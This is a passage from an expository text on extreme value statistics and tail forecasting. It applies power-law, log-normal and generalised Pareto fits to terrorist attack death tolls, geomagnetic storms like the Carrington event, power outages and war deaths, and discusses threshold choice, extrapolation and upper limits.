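For any n, the chance that the largest of n cases is less than z times x_min · n^(1/κ), the size that one case in n exceeds, is about exp(−z^(−κ)). At κ = 1.4, the largest case has a 90% chance of falling between 0.46 and 8.3 times that size. This range is as wide for a million cases as for a hundred, so a longer record does not make the next record-breaking size easier to predict in relative terms.

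The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem generalises this result. For almost any distribution, if the rescaled maximum settles into a stable shape at all, the shape must be one of three. The one above, called Fréchet, arises from power-law tails. The Gumbel arises from lighter tails, including the exponential, the bell curve and the log-normal. The Weibull arises from many distributions with an upper limit. The generalised extreme value distribution combines them into one formula:

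G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)).

Here μ sets the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape. A power-law tail has ξ = 1/κ, so a larger ξ means a heavier tail. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution, and a negative ξ implies an upper limit on sizes.

To use the theorem, a forecaster can divide a record into blocks, such as years of daily rainfall, and fit G to the largest value in each. This wastes data, because the second-wettest day of a stormy year may exceed the wettest day of a dry one. The alternative is to keep every case above a threshold u. According to a second theorem, named after Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, the excess over a high enough threshold approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

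P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The left side is the chance that a case exceeds u by more than y, given that it exceeds u. An exact power law is the special case σ = ξu. Letting σ differ from ξu helps when a tail approaches a power law only gradually, but the forecaster must then estimate both ξ and σ from the same few cases.

### Bias and variance in the threshold

Both theorems describe limits, but a real threshold is always finite. Lowering the threshold brings in cases that don't yet follow the limiting form, which biases the estimate, while raising it leaves fewer cases, which makes the estimate vary more from sample to sample. Suppose, for example, that the chance of exceeding x is 1/(1 + x), which is close to a power law with κ = 1 when x is large but not when x is small. The table shows the average Hill estimate for a record of 10,000 cases from this distribution.

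| Threshold | Cases above it | Average estimate of κ (true value 1) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 909 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 99 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The middle threshold has the smallest total error. The lowest one gives a precise but biased estimate, and its standard error does not reflect the bias. Using the generalised Pareto distribution would avoid the bias because it fits this example exactly at every threshold, but real tails seldom fit it exactly.

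Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 ways of choosing the threshold and find none that is best for all distributions. They note that as a record grows, the number of cases above the threshold should rise but their share of the record should fall, so a fixed rule such as "use the top 10%" is wrong in principle. They also suggest a minimum of about 20 cases. *Intensity-Based Estimation of Extreme Value Models for Highly Censored Data* (2026) describes choosing the threshold as an open problem.

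For mild tails, the choice of method may matter little to the forecast. Belzile and Davison applied many of the methods to 3,311 wet summer days in Padova, Italy, between 1878 and 2016. Fourteen of the methods used between 34 and 663 days and gave values of ξ from 0.07 to 0.24, which correspond to κ from about 14 down to about 4. Yet their estimates of the daily summer rainfall exceeded once a century on average ranged only from 108 to 125 millimetres. These estimates required little extrapolation, because the record covers 139 years.

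In Belzile and Davison's simulations, maximum likelihood became less accurate when the tail was heavy, with ξ at 0.5 or above (κ at 2 or below). The sizes of wars, terrorist attacks and large cities all have κ below 2, although Belzile and Davison regard such tails as rare in applications.

### When counting does better

The simplest estimate of a tail probability, which requires no theory, is the share of recorded cases above the size of interest. Its relative error is about 1/√(np), where n is the number of recorded cases, p is the tail probability, and np is the expected number of cases above that size. With ten such cases, the estimate is typically off by about a third.

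Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025) compared counting with fitted tails in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, a Winter Simulation Conference paper. They asked how many cases a forecaster needs for an estimate to fall within 10% of the true probability, p, 95% of the time. They put the number at roughly 480/p for counting, while the usual bell-curve approximation gives 384/p.

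A forecaster who knows that sizes follow a power law above a known threshold needs far fewer cases. The estimated chance p of exceeding x is (x/x_min)^(−κ). With n cases, κ has a relative error of 1/√n, so the relative error of p is about ln(1/p)/√n. The number of cases required therefore grows only with the square of ln(1/p). The last column applies this formula.

| Probability to estimate | Cases needed for counting | Cases needed if the sizes certainly follow a power law |
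|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.8 million | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 480 million | 73,000 |

The advantage disappears if the forecaster only assumes a generalised Pareto tail. Ahn and colleagues drew data from such a distribution, with κ = 2, so the theory held exactly, but fitting still needed more data than counting for probabilities of about one in a million or higher. They note that researchers usually apply extreme value methods to probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, well inside the range where counting did better. In another test, where the tail was close to a generalised Pareto but not exactly one, more than a billion cases were not enough to bring the fitted estimate of a probability of about one in a million within 10% of the true value at any threshold they tried.

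The study's strict 10% target and its fitting method limit how far the result extends. Few forecasts of wars or start-ups need that much precision. Ahn and colleagues estimated the scale from averages of the data, which are unstable when the variance is infinite, as it is at κ = 2. Other estimators might need fewer cases.

An earlier comparison, *Analysis and Simulation of Extremes and Rare Events in Complex Systems* (Carney, Kantz and Nicol, 2020), found the opposite when estimating rare events in three simulated systems, one of them a climate model. The researchers gave each method the same amount of computing and checked the results against a much longer run. Fitting the generalised extreme value distribution to block maxima did better than counting and better than two specialised methods that steer simulations towards rare events. One of the three systems produces values that follow a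 bell curve, so the results may disagree because the tails differ in weight.

Counting also works only if the record contains cases beyond the size of interest. None of the ten invented values exceeds 1,000, so counting would put the chance of exceeding it at zero. A record of 500 cases contains, on average, only 0.5 cases of a size reached once in a thousand cases. A power law fitted to the same record would estimate the probability of that size to within about 31%, if the power law is correct. Forecasters with short records therefore have to assume a family of distributions, and the choice can matter more than any error in fitting it. Ahn and colleagues describe a data set with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2. The chance of exceeding 16.3 is about 4 in a million under a bell curve and about 1,000 times higher under a generalised Pareto fit.

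### Why short records rarely separate a power law from a log-normal

A log-normal with a large σ has an apparent tail index that barely changes over the range of sizes in a short record, so it can be mistaken for a power law.

The best-fitting log-normal, with σ of about 3.5, makes the ten values only 1.05 times as probable as the best-fitting power law does, so no test could favor either one. But the log-normal gives a 1.7% chance that a case above 10 exceeds 1,000, compared with 2.6% under the power law. For 10,000 the chances are 0.12% and 0.42%, and for 100,000 the power law's chance is twelve times as large.

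Even a much longer record may not show whether the tail follows a power law or a log-normal. For example, a log-normal and a power law with κ = 1.4 can have the same median and the same top 1%. If the data come from the log-normal and we fit only the top 1%, a standard test needs several hundred cases above the threshold, and so tens of thousands in the whole record, to have an even chance of detecting that the data aren't from a power law. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, their test could not reject a power law for log-normal or even exponential data when the sample had 100 cases or fewer.

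Clauset and colleagues also applied the full procedure to 24 data sets for which other researchers had proposed power laws. Seven failed the simulation test, including the net worth of the 400 richest Americans. The likelihood comparison did not rule out the log-normal for any of the 17 that passed. They considered the support for a power law convincing only for word frequencies in *Moby Dick*. A power law, a log-normal and a stretched exponential all remained plausible for wars, terrorist attacks, cities and citations.

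A large record can sometimes settle whether a tail follows a power law. *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* (2026) examines the distances that people travel, which earlier studies had described as a power law. A likelihood comparison favoured the log-normal over the power law in every subsample, from 1,000 to 2 million trips. In subsamples of a few thousand trips, however, the longest 14 to 16% still looked like a power law, and at 10,000 trips they no longer did. Pooling trips from different people also made the tail look more like a power law. A test rejected the power law for 53% of individual travellers but only 17% of pooled samples of the same size.

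When several tail distributions are consistent with the data, Clauset and colleagues recommend choosing between them by considering which process could have produced the sizes. This helps only if the process is known in detail, since random growth can produce either a power-law or a lognormal tail. Otherwise, a forecaster can calculate the probability of a very large outcome under each of these distributions and report the range.

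## From a fitted tail to the probability of a catastrophe

A fitted tail gives the chance that a single case is very large. To forecast a catastrophe over some period, a forecaster also needs to know how many cases the period will bring. If each of n cases independently has a chance q of being catastrophic, the chance that none of them is catastrophic is (1 − q)^n, so

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−nq).

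The product nq is the expected number of catastrophes. When nq is small, the chance of at least one catastrophe is almost equal to nq. The chance is 63% when nq is 1 and 95% when nq is 3.

Clauset and Woodard used this calculation to estimate the chance that the world would see an attack at least as deadly as the one on New York on 11 September 2001 between 1968 and 2007. They put that attack's death toll at 2,749. Their source, the RAND-MIPT database, lists 13,274 attacks in that period that killed at least one person.

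### The calculation by hand

Of those attacks, 994 (7.5%) killed ten people or more, and above that threshold the death tolls fit a power law with κ = 1.4. The chance that a given one of the 994 kills at least 2,749 people is (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600. Across all 994 attacks, that implies 0.38 expected attacks of that size and a 32% chance of at least one.

The threshold matters even in this simple version. In 2009 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, ran a similar calculation with a power law that began at one death, and reported a probability of 23% for 1968–2006. Clauset and Woodard repeated it with better inputs and got 18%. A power law with κ = 1.4 that begins at one death implies that 4.0% of deadly attacks kill ten or more people. The true share is 7.5%, so the calculation leaves out almost half of these attacks.

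### Allowing for an uncertain tail

The hand calculation treats κ and the threshold as known. To account for uncertainty in both, Clauset and Woodard repeated the calculation on bootstrap samples of the data.

They first removed the New York attack from the record, because including it would make the fitted tail heavier and so make the attack look more probable. Removing it has little effect, since nearly a thousand other attacks are above the threshold. By the maximum likelihood formula, putting it back would lower κ by about 0.01 and raise the expected number of attacks at least as large by about 6%.

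Next they drew an artificial record of the same length at random from the remaining attacks, so that some attacks appeared several times and others not at all. They fitted a tail to this record, counted the attacks above the threshold, added one for the attack they had removed, and calculated the chance that at least one would reach 2,749 deaths. They did this 10,000 times. Their estimate is the average of the 10,000 chances, and the interval is the middle 90% of them.

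With the threshold fixed at ten deaths, the average chance that a deadly attack is a catastrophe is 0.000027. Over 13,274 deadly attacks, that gives 0.36 expected catastrophes, so the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.36), or about 30%, which agrees with the published 29.9%.

The 30% chance works like a p-value, because it is the chance of an attack at least as large as the largest on record. If the tail model is correct, this chance is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Clauset and Woodard would have called the attack an outlier if the chance had been below 1%, so 30% is an ordinary result.

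They checked the algorithm on synthetic data in two ways. In one test, they drew records from a known power law and compared the estimated chance of the largest value with the true one. The average error was small even with fewer than 100 cases and approached one percentage point as records neared 5,000 cases. In the other, they planted a real outlier, a value with a true chance of 0.1%. The estimate was about right once the record had a few hundred cases but could be far too high in very short records. Both tests used data that follow a power law exactly, so they support the procedure but don't show whether terrorist attacks have that tail. Cui and colleagues found that the algorithm's intervals can miss the true chance too often if the tail is only roughly a power law.

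### Four tails fitted to one record

Clauset and Woodard ran the bootstrap with four versions of the tail. The third column multiplies their chance per attack by 13,274.

| Tail | Chance per deadly attack | Expected number, 1968–2007 | Chance of at least one | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold fixed at 10 | 1 in 37,000 | 0.36 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold estimated each time | 1 in 29,000 | 0.46 | 35% | 18–67% |
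| Stretched exponential, threshold 10 | 1 in 64,000 | 0.21 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal, threshold 10 | 1 in 111,000 | 0.12 | 11% | 6–17% |

The published range is therefore 11–35%. Estimating the threshold separately in each artificial record makes the interval much wider. About half of the records give a threshold of 9 or 10 deaths, but 15% give 4 or 5. In that 15%, κ averages 1.21 instead of 1.40, and these heavier tails raise the upper end of the interval to 67%.

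The log-normal's interval lies entirely below the first power law's. Each interval covers only the uncertainty within its own family of tails, and the choice of family changes the estimate by more than that. All three families remain plausible for terrorist attacks, so the data do not help with the choice. For this reason, Clauset and Woodard chose not to average the models. Averaging would have produced a single estimate with a misleadingly narrow interval.

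### Forecasts for 2012–2021

To forecast a future decade, Clauset and Woodard put the New York attack back into the record, refitted the tails above ten deaths, and had to assume how many attacks would occur, which they had no good way to estimate. The database lists 180 deadly attacks in 1999 and 3,555 in 2006, a 20-fold rise that came largely from Iraq and Afghanistan. The share of attacks that killed ten or more stayed near 8.3% throughout, so they assumed that share and chose three round numbers for the yearly number of deadly attacks: 400 as in 1998–2002, 2,000 as in 2007, and a pessimistic 10,000.

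| Tail | 400 deadly attacks a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 4% | 19% | 64% |

The rate matters at least as much as the tail because the forecast depends on their product. At any given rate, moving from the log-normal to the power law roughly triples the expected number of catastrophes, while the highest of the three rates is 25 times the lowest. The tail is also fitted to 994 attacks, whereas the future rate depends on which wars start and end.

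A forecaster who can't choose among the three rates should average the three chances, which gives 51% for the power law. Averaging the rates first gives about 4,100 attacks a year and a chance of roughly 70%. That chance is too high, because even a very high rate can't raise the chance above 100%.

In a published comment on the paper, the mathematician George Mohler (2013) tried to estimate the attack rate instead of assuming it. He fitted a model in which the rate fluctuates but tends to return to a long-run level, using attacks with ten or more deaths between 1980 and 2011. His simulations put most of the probability on between 1,000 and 3,000 such attacks in 2012–2021. The middle scenario implies about 1,650, so Mohler judged it the most likely of the three. With κ = 1.4, the two ends of his range still correspond to a 32% and a 68% chance of a catastrophe.

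### What happened

No attack of that size happened in those ten years. In January 2024 the attacks of 11 September were still the deadliest since 1970, according to Statista. The deadliest attacks of 2024 and 2025 killed 237 and 120 people, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026).

The attack rate is harder to settle, even in hindsight. START's *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020), from the University of Maryland centre that maintains the Global Terrorism Database, counts nearly 17,000 attacks in 2014 and 8,473 in 2019, deadly or not. In 1970–2007, 39% of the attacks in that database were deadly. If that share held, there were about 6,600 deadly attacks in 2014 and 3,300 in 2019, both well above the middle scenario. But the database defines terrorism more broadly than RAND-MIPT does, and lists nearly three times as many deadly attacks for roughly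 the same four decades. Scaling down by that ratio gives 2,300 and 1,150. Some of the growth may also come from changes in data collection, which START took over from another institute in November 2011, weeks before the forecast period began. Estimates of deaths also differ. START reports more than 44,000 deaths in the peak year of 2014, including attackers, while the Institute for Economics & Peace, using a different database, reports a peak of 10,882 in 2015. The middle scenario seems to describe the decade fairly well, to within roughly a factor of three.

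At that rate, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe was 54% under the power law and 81% under the log-normal. The quiet decade therefore favours the log-normal by a factor of 1.5, which would raise its probability only from 50% to 60% for someone who began by thinking the two equally likely. The power law's forecast would look implausible at the usual 5% level only after five such decades in a row, and the log-normal's only after fourteen. Only the power law with 10,000 attacks a year fits the quiet decade poorly. That combination left a 6% chance of one, and the attack rate is the obvious assumption to doubt.

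Attacks somewhat below the catastrophic size are frequent enough to check the forecast sooner. The middle scenario implies about 66 attacks with at least 100 deaths over the decade. According to Zenko's *Orlando Massacre and Global Terrorism*, the Global Terrorism Database lists 28 attacks that killed more than 100 people in 2014 alone. RAND-MIPT lists 33 for its whole period from 1968, excluding New York. Extending a tail with κ = 1.4 from the 28 attacks in 2014 gives 0.27 expected attacks with 2,749 or more deaths for that year. The figure falls to 0.05 with κ = 1.9, which Clauset and Woodard estimated from the Global Terrorism Database above a threshold of 39 deaths. Their fit failed the usual simulation test, possibly because so many of the database's death tolls are round numbers. It gave a 53% chance of an attack that large in 1970–2007, with an interval of 12–85%.

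### Objections to the tail

Paddock (2013) explains in her *Editorial* that the *Annals of Applied Statistics* chose the paper for discussion at a conference in Montreal. The journal printed it with six comments, including those by Mohler and by Cui and colleagues.

In another of the six, the statisticians Reich and Porter fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, which, unlike a power law, can curve on a log-log plot. They also left out the New York attack.

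| Threshold (deaths) | Attacks above it | Shape ξ | Chance of an attack of 2,749 deaths | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 853 | 0.56 | 8.9% | 3–18% |
| 50 | 102 | 0.34 | 1.0% | 0–7% |
| 100 | 33 | −0.03 | 0.0% | 0–0.2% |

By this analysis the attack was an outlier. Reich and Porter compare the problem to extreme rainfall in the southern United States, where ordinary thunderstorms are a poor guide to tropical storms, and they doubt that 853 attacks are comparable to 11 September. Similarly, Mohler found that for attacks with explosives, a single power law gave a 37% chance of a catastrophe but fitted the largest 40 to 50 attacks poorly. A power law with a bend at 80 deaths gave about 4%. He blames the poor fit on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov method of choosing the threshold, because when the threshold is low, the largest attacks are such a small share of the cases that fitting them poorly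 barely affects the distance the method minimizes.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, answer that flexible tails are prone to overfitting as the threshold rises and leaves fewer cases. They add that statisticians have no settled way to compare models fitted to samples of different sizes. This is a good reply to the result in the last row of the table, where only 33 attacks remain and the interval for ξ runs from −0.45 to 0.25. Leaving out New York is proper in a test for outliers, but a forecaster who did so would discard the most relevant observation, the one case that contradicts a light tail. The reply works less well at a threshold of 50, where 102 attacks remain and the estimate is still only 1%.

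Reich and Porter acknowledge that the power law's estimates change little with the threshold. This stability is weak evidence that the tail is straight, because it comes partly from using a line with one adjustable slope, which cannot fit a bend.

In their rejoinder, Clauset and Woodard also defend the power law as the only tail with published mechanisms for the frequency of large terrorist attacks. This argument is weaker, because they concede that researchers still dispute which mechanism, if any, is correct, and because small changes to a growth process can turn a power law into a log-normal.

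### Pooling and independence

The calculation treats all 13,274 attacks as draws from one unchanging distribution. The political scientist Jeff Gill objects that terrorism in Western Europe fell steeply after the end of groups such as the Provisional IRA, while Chechen attacks became regular in Eastern Europe, where terrorism had been almost unknown before the Soviet collapse. He suspects that the two clusters of estimated thresholds, near 5 and near 10, reflect two or more eras. The database also changed in 1998. Entries from before then are mainly international attacks and make up only 12% of the total, so most of the forty-year record comes from its last ten years.

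Clauset and Woodard's own checks support the objection. The pre-1998 attacks alone, with κ = 0.92, give a 48% chance of a catastrophe, while the full record gives 35%. The full record includes the pre-1998 attacks and cannot be less likely to contain a catastrophe than they are, so at least one of the two estimates is off, though their intervals overlap. Fitting a separate tail for each type of weapon raises the total to 56%. For attacks in developed countries, the chance is 3% if the algorithm chooses the threshold and 23% if the threshold is fixed at ten. All of these estimates are above 1%, which supports the narrow conclusion that 11 September was not a statistical outlier, but as estimates of risk they range from 3% to 56%.

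Independence between attacks is a separate assumption, and it is clearly false. Schoenberg, a statistician at UCLA, expects attacks to cluster, as earthquakes and their aftershocks do. He points out that death tolls could follow a power law closely whether or not the attacks are independent. The good fit is therefore not evidence of independence, although Clauset and Woodard used it to justify that assumption.

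If only the timing of attacks is clustered, the estimate for 1968–2007 stands, because the number of attacks is known, but the number in a future decade becomes harder to predict. If very large attacks tend to come together, the expected number stays the same and the chance of at least one falls. If they always came in pairs, the expected 0.36 attacks would amount to 0.18 expected pairs, and the chance would drop from 30% to about 16%. Clauset and Woodard correctly reply that their framework does not require independence and could include such correlations, but every figure they published assumes independence.

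Later work has relaxed both assumptions. *Spatio-temporal extreme event modeling of terror insurgencies* (2021) sets a separate threshold for each region. *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (2026) fits the RAND data with a model in which one extreme event can raise the chance of others soon after. The 2026 paper uses worldwide deaths per day, so it doesn't matter whether 11 September is counted as one attack or three.

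White, another discussant, doubts how far historical rates can be used to forecast human behaviour. A forecaster in 1864 would have expected no assassinations of American presidents, since there had been none, but three of the next ten presidents were killed. Extrapolating from those years would have given about five assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was only one after 1901.

Mohler's comment includes a check that needs no new data. With κ = 1.4, one in twenty records of 994 severe attacks would contain an attack with more than about 12,000 deaths, and one in a hundred would contain an attack with more than 37,000. He asks whether attackers with knives or firearms could kill that many people. If they could not, the actual tail for their attacks must fall below the fitted power law somewhere beyond the largest recorded attack.

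## How far a tail can be extended beyond the largest observed case

A forecaster can check a fitted tail against actual cases only up to the largest one on record. Any forecast beyond that assumes the tail keeps the same shape, and the record doesn't show where that shape stops holding.

The usual intervals understate the uncertainty in extending a tail because they cover only the error in the exponent κ, whose effect grows slowly with size. Suppose a hundred cases follow a power law with κ = 1.4. The standard error of κ is 0.14, and the largest case should be near 27 times the threshold. If κ is off by one standard error, the estimated chance of exceeding that size is off by a factor of about 1.6. The factor is 2.2 at ten times that size and 3.0 at a hundred times. The gap between a power law and a log-normal that agree on the top 1% of cases grows much faster, and at a hundred times that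 size their estimates of the chance differ by a factor of more than 40,000.

### The Carrington storm

In September 1859 an eruption on the Sun set off one of the strongest geomagnetic storms ever recorded, known as the Carrington event after the astronomer who saw the flare. Several telegraph stations reported faults, and some were unusable for hours. A storm that size would probably do much more damage today, especially to power grids.

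Researchers measure geomagnetic storms by the Dst index, the hourly change in the Earth's magnetic field near the equator, averaged around the globe. It stays between about −20 and 20 nanotesla (nT) on quiet days, and stronger storms make it more negative. The strongest storm since the index began in 1957 reached −589 nT in March 1989 and cut off power to six million people in Quebec. The storm of May 2024, the strongest in two decades, reached −412 nT, according to *A Pileup of Coronal Mass Ejections Produced the Largest Geomagnetic Storm* (2024). Estimates for the 1859 Carrington event include −850 nT and an earlier −1,760 nT. Forecasting another storm of that size therefore means extending the modern record by a factor of 1.4 or 3, depending on the estimate.

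*Extreme geomagnetic storms* (Riley and Love, 2017), a US Geological Survey study, estimated the chance of such a storm in the next decade under two tail distributions. The table compares its results with the most cited earlier estimate, from *On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events* (Pete Riley, 2012), and a later one, from *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm* (Moriña, Serra and colleagues, 2019). Brackets show 95% intervals.

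| Estimate | Tail | Chance per decade, −850 nT or stronger | Chance per decade, −1,760 nT or stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riley (2012) | Power law | 12% | 1.5% |
| Riley and Love | Power law | 10.3% (0.9–18.7%) | not given |
| Riley and Love | Log-normal | 3.0% (0.6–9.0%) | not given |
| Moriña and colleagues | Exponential | 0.92% (0.46–1.88%) | 0.0005% |

The highest estimate is 13 times the lowest at −850 nT and 3,000 times the lowest at −1,760 nT. Yermolaev, Lodkina and colleagues (2012), in *Occurrence rate of extreme magnetic storms*, extrapolated from the storms of 1976–2000 and expected a storm of −1,760 nT about once in 500 years. That is about a 2% chance per decade, close to Riley's figure.

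Most of the disagreement comes from the tail. Riley's two figures imply a κ of about 3, so doubling the size of a storm makes it about eight times rarer. Under the exponential tail of Moriña and colleagues, every further 100 nT makes the typical wait 3.4 times longer, whatever the size of the storm. They also replaced the usual assumption that storms arrive at a constant rate with a model in which a storm becomes less likely the longer ago the last one was. They say this change explains part of the gap between their estimate and Riley's, but it seems to narrow the gap. Their model implies an average wait of about 2,000 years for a storm of −850 nT, which at a constant rate would give 0.5% per decade instead of 0.92%.

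David Roodman had already objected, in a post for the funder Open Philanthropy, that Riley assumed a power law without testing it. In Coefficient Giving's *Updating my risk estimate for the geomagnetic big one*, he calls Riley's 12% "an unrepresentative extrapolation from history" and reports that the data favour an exponential tail. Moriña and colleagues then ran the simulation test of Clauset and colleagues on the storms since 1957. It rejected the power law (p below 0.0001) and left the exponential barely plausible (p = 0.1). Judgement can also change the estimate when the tail stays the same. *Solar extreme events* (2015) notes that an independent assessment of essentially the same information as Riley's gave 3%. It also argues that a straight power law must overestimate the risk, because indirect traces of past bursts of solar particles suggest that the largest are rarer than such a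 law implies.

Older storms suggest a higher rate than Moriña and colleagues estimated. They assumed that no storm had reached −850 nT since 1859. *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February* (2025) conservatively estimates that month's storm at −834 nT or stronger and describes it as comparable to those of 1859 and May 1921. If all three reached −850 nT, the model of Moriña and colleagues gives only about a 1 in 300 chance that two more storms would follow the first as quickly as they did. Two storms in the 167 years after 1859 correspond to an 11% chance per decade, almost the same as Riley's estimate. However, a rate based on only two storms is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 35%. The count also depends on whether the 1872 storm is included, since its conservative estimate falls 16 nT short of the threshold.

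Forecasts agree much better when they stay close to the largest observed case. *Extreme solar events* (2022) lists three studies of storms between −589 and −663 nT that used different periods and methods, and all of them give waiting times of 60 to 100 years. Forecasts also depend on whether they count flares or storms on Earth. Elvidge and Angling (2016), in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Determining the Probability of Carrington-Like Solar Flares*, expect a flare like Carrington's about once a century, or once in 30 years in the worst case. But a flare need not cause a storm on Earth. In July 2012, for example, a large eruption missed the planet.

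The modern record is evidence against the power law and the historical storms are evidence against the exponential, so the data probably can't narrow the estimate beyond a range of roughly 1% to 10% per decade. Riley and Love add that their figures may be upper limits if the Sun is entering a quieter period.

### Upper limits

No real quantity can grow forever. A war cannot kill more people than are alive, and a paper cannot have more citations than there are later papers to cite it. According to *Extreme solar events*, one calculation puts the physical limit for geomagnetic storms near −2,500 nT, beyond which the Earth's magnetic field could no longer hold the charged particles that cause the disturbance, and another puts it near −2,000 nT.

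The simplest way to include a ceiling H is to cut the power law off there and rescale the rest:

P(X ≥ x) = (x^(−κ) − H^(−κ)) / (x_min^(−κ) − H^(−κ)), for x between x_min and H.

Statisticians call a power law with a fixed maximum size truncated or bounded. A tapered power law has no fixed maximum and bends downward gradually. One version multiplies the density by e^(−λx), so on log-log axes the tail is nearly straight for sizes up to about 1/λ, then falls about as fast as an exponential.

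Truncating the tail hardly changes forecasts for sizes far below the limit. With κ = 3, a limit of −2,500 nT lowers the chance of a −850 nT storm by 4%, and a limit of −2,000 nT lowers it by 8%. The same limits lower the chance of a −1,760 nT storm by 35% and 68%.

Estimating a ceiling from past cases is much harder, because only cases close to the ceiling carry any information about it, so the limit has to come from knowledge of the process that produces them. A hundred cases from an unlimited power law with κ = 1.4 have an 85% chance of all staying below 100 times the threshold, so the absence of larger cases is poor evidence of a limit there. Using the largest recorded case as the ceiling is worse, because it assumes that no future case will be larger.

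### An average that depends on the ceiling

A ceiling matters most for the average, which is infinite for a power law with κ of 1 or less but must be finite for any bounded quantity. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, propose a way to calculate it. Standard extreme value methods assume that a heavy tail has no limit, so they first stretch the scale. A size Y between a minimum L and a ceiling H becomes

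Z = L − H · ln((H − Y) / (H − L)).

Well below the ceiling, Z and Y are almost equal. With a ceiling of 8 billion people, the 16.6 million battle deaths of the Second World War rise by only about 17,000. As Y approaches H, Z goes to infinity. The forecaster fits a tail to the values of Z, converts that tail back to the original scale and takes the average there. If Z follows a power law with κ below 1 above L, and H is much larger than L, the average is about

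L · Γ(1 − κ) · (H/L)^(1−κ),

where Γ is the gamma function.

In Clauset's fit for interstate wars, for example, κ is 0.53 above 7,061 battle deaths. Γ(0.47) is 1.88, so a ceiling of 8 billion gives an average of about 9.3 million deaths per war above the threshold. A record of fifty such wars would typically average less than a million. Cirillo and Taleb applied a similar method to two thousand years of conflicts, with the world population as the ceiling, and also found that the implied average in the tail was considerably larger than the average of the recorded wars.

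Short records usually miss the cases that dominate the average. The method corrects for this bias, but the corrected average is still uncertain. Eight billion is an implausibly high ceiling for battle deaths, and lowering it to 800 million cuts the average from 9.3 million to 3.2 million. Cutting the power law off at 8 billion, instead of stretching the scale, gives 5.6 million. About 97% of the 9.3 million comes from wars deadlier than any in the data. Because the result depends on both the assumed tail and the assumed ceiling, a forecaster should report it for several ceilings.

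### Power outages

A blackout can affect at most every customer on the network. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, by Arslan Ahmad and Ian Dobson, measures each event by the minutes of lost supply per customer served. At five American utilities, the tail index ranges from 0.71 to 1.44. Ahmad and Dobson set the maximum event size at 43,830 minutes, a month-long blackout of all customers, and call this a rough estimate. At the first utility, where the tail index is 0.83, the largest event in six years was 820 minutes, so the forecast extends to 53 times that size.

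With the ceiling, the average is finite but still impractical to estimate. To know it within about 10%, the first utility would need some 160,000 large events, which would take 1,200 years at its rate of about 134 a year. The requirement also depends on the choice of tail. At the fourth utility, it is 110,000 events under a truncated power law and 7,700 under a truncated log-normal. Ahmad and Dobson therefore track the average *logarithm* of event size, which needs only a few years of data. Its inverse is the Hill estimate of κ.

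The power laws fit the recorded blackouts fairly well. The largest event at each utility is 0.4 to 3.6 times the size that one event in a record of that length should exceed, a range that chance could easily produce. This is a weak check, because the largest event also helped determine κ. Ahmad and Dobson did not compare the extended tails with later blackouts. They argue that extrapolating is still better than ignoring larger blackouts, since the largest possible one has probably not happened yet.

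Extending a tail can go wrong when a record mixes several causes. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages*, counted failed lines in 558 large events at one utility and found κ = 1.3. Splitting the events by cause gave κ of 2.51 for miscellaneous causes, 1.03 for trees and 0.50 for weather. The weather group has only 29 events, so it has little influence on the pooled fit, but its tail is the heaviest and dominates at large enough sizes.

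Extending the weather tail on its own also causes problems. With κ = 0.50, the largest of the 29 events should have around 7,700 outages, more than the 5,000 that Ahmad and Dobson assume for a blackout of the entire system. The largest observed event of any kind had 1,540. Under this tail, the chance that all 29 events would have no more than that is about 10%, so the tail may steepen before reaching the 5,000 ceiling, or the small sample may have made it look too heavy.

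### Giants from a separate mechanism

The physicist Didier Sornette argues in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) that some of the largest events don't belong to the power-law tail. He proposes that an extra mechanism, such as a feedback that takes over once a system passes a tipping point, can make them far larger than the power law of smaller events predicts. He calls these events "dragon kings", and his examples include the size of Paris among French cities, large falls in financial markets and some epileptic seizures. If he is right, extending the tail underestimates the risk, but a system approaching a tipping point may show warning signs that would not precede an ordinary draw from a power law.

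Pisarenko and Sornette (2012), in *Robust statistical tests of Dragon-Kings beyond power law distributions*, test whether the largest cases are outliers from the power law that fits the rest. The test uses the fact that the logarithms of power-law sizes follow an exponential distribution. The forecaster sorts the logarithms from largest to smallest and takes the gap between each one and the next, ending with the gap between the smallest and the logarithm of the threshold. The forecaster then multiplies the first gap by 1, the second by 2 and so on. If every case comes from one power law, the resulting numbers all have the same expected value, 1/κ. The test divides the average for the top one or few cases by the average for the rest, and treats the top cases as outliers if the F distribution shows that the ratio is too large to put down to chance.

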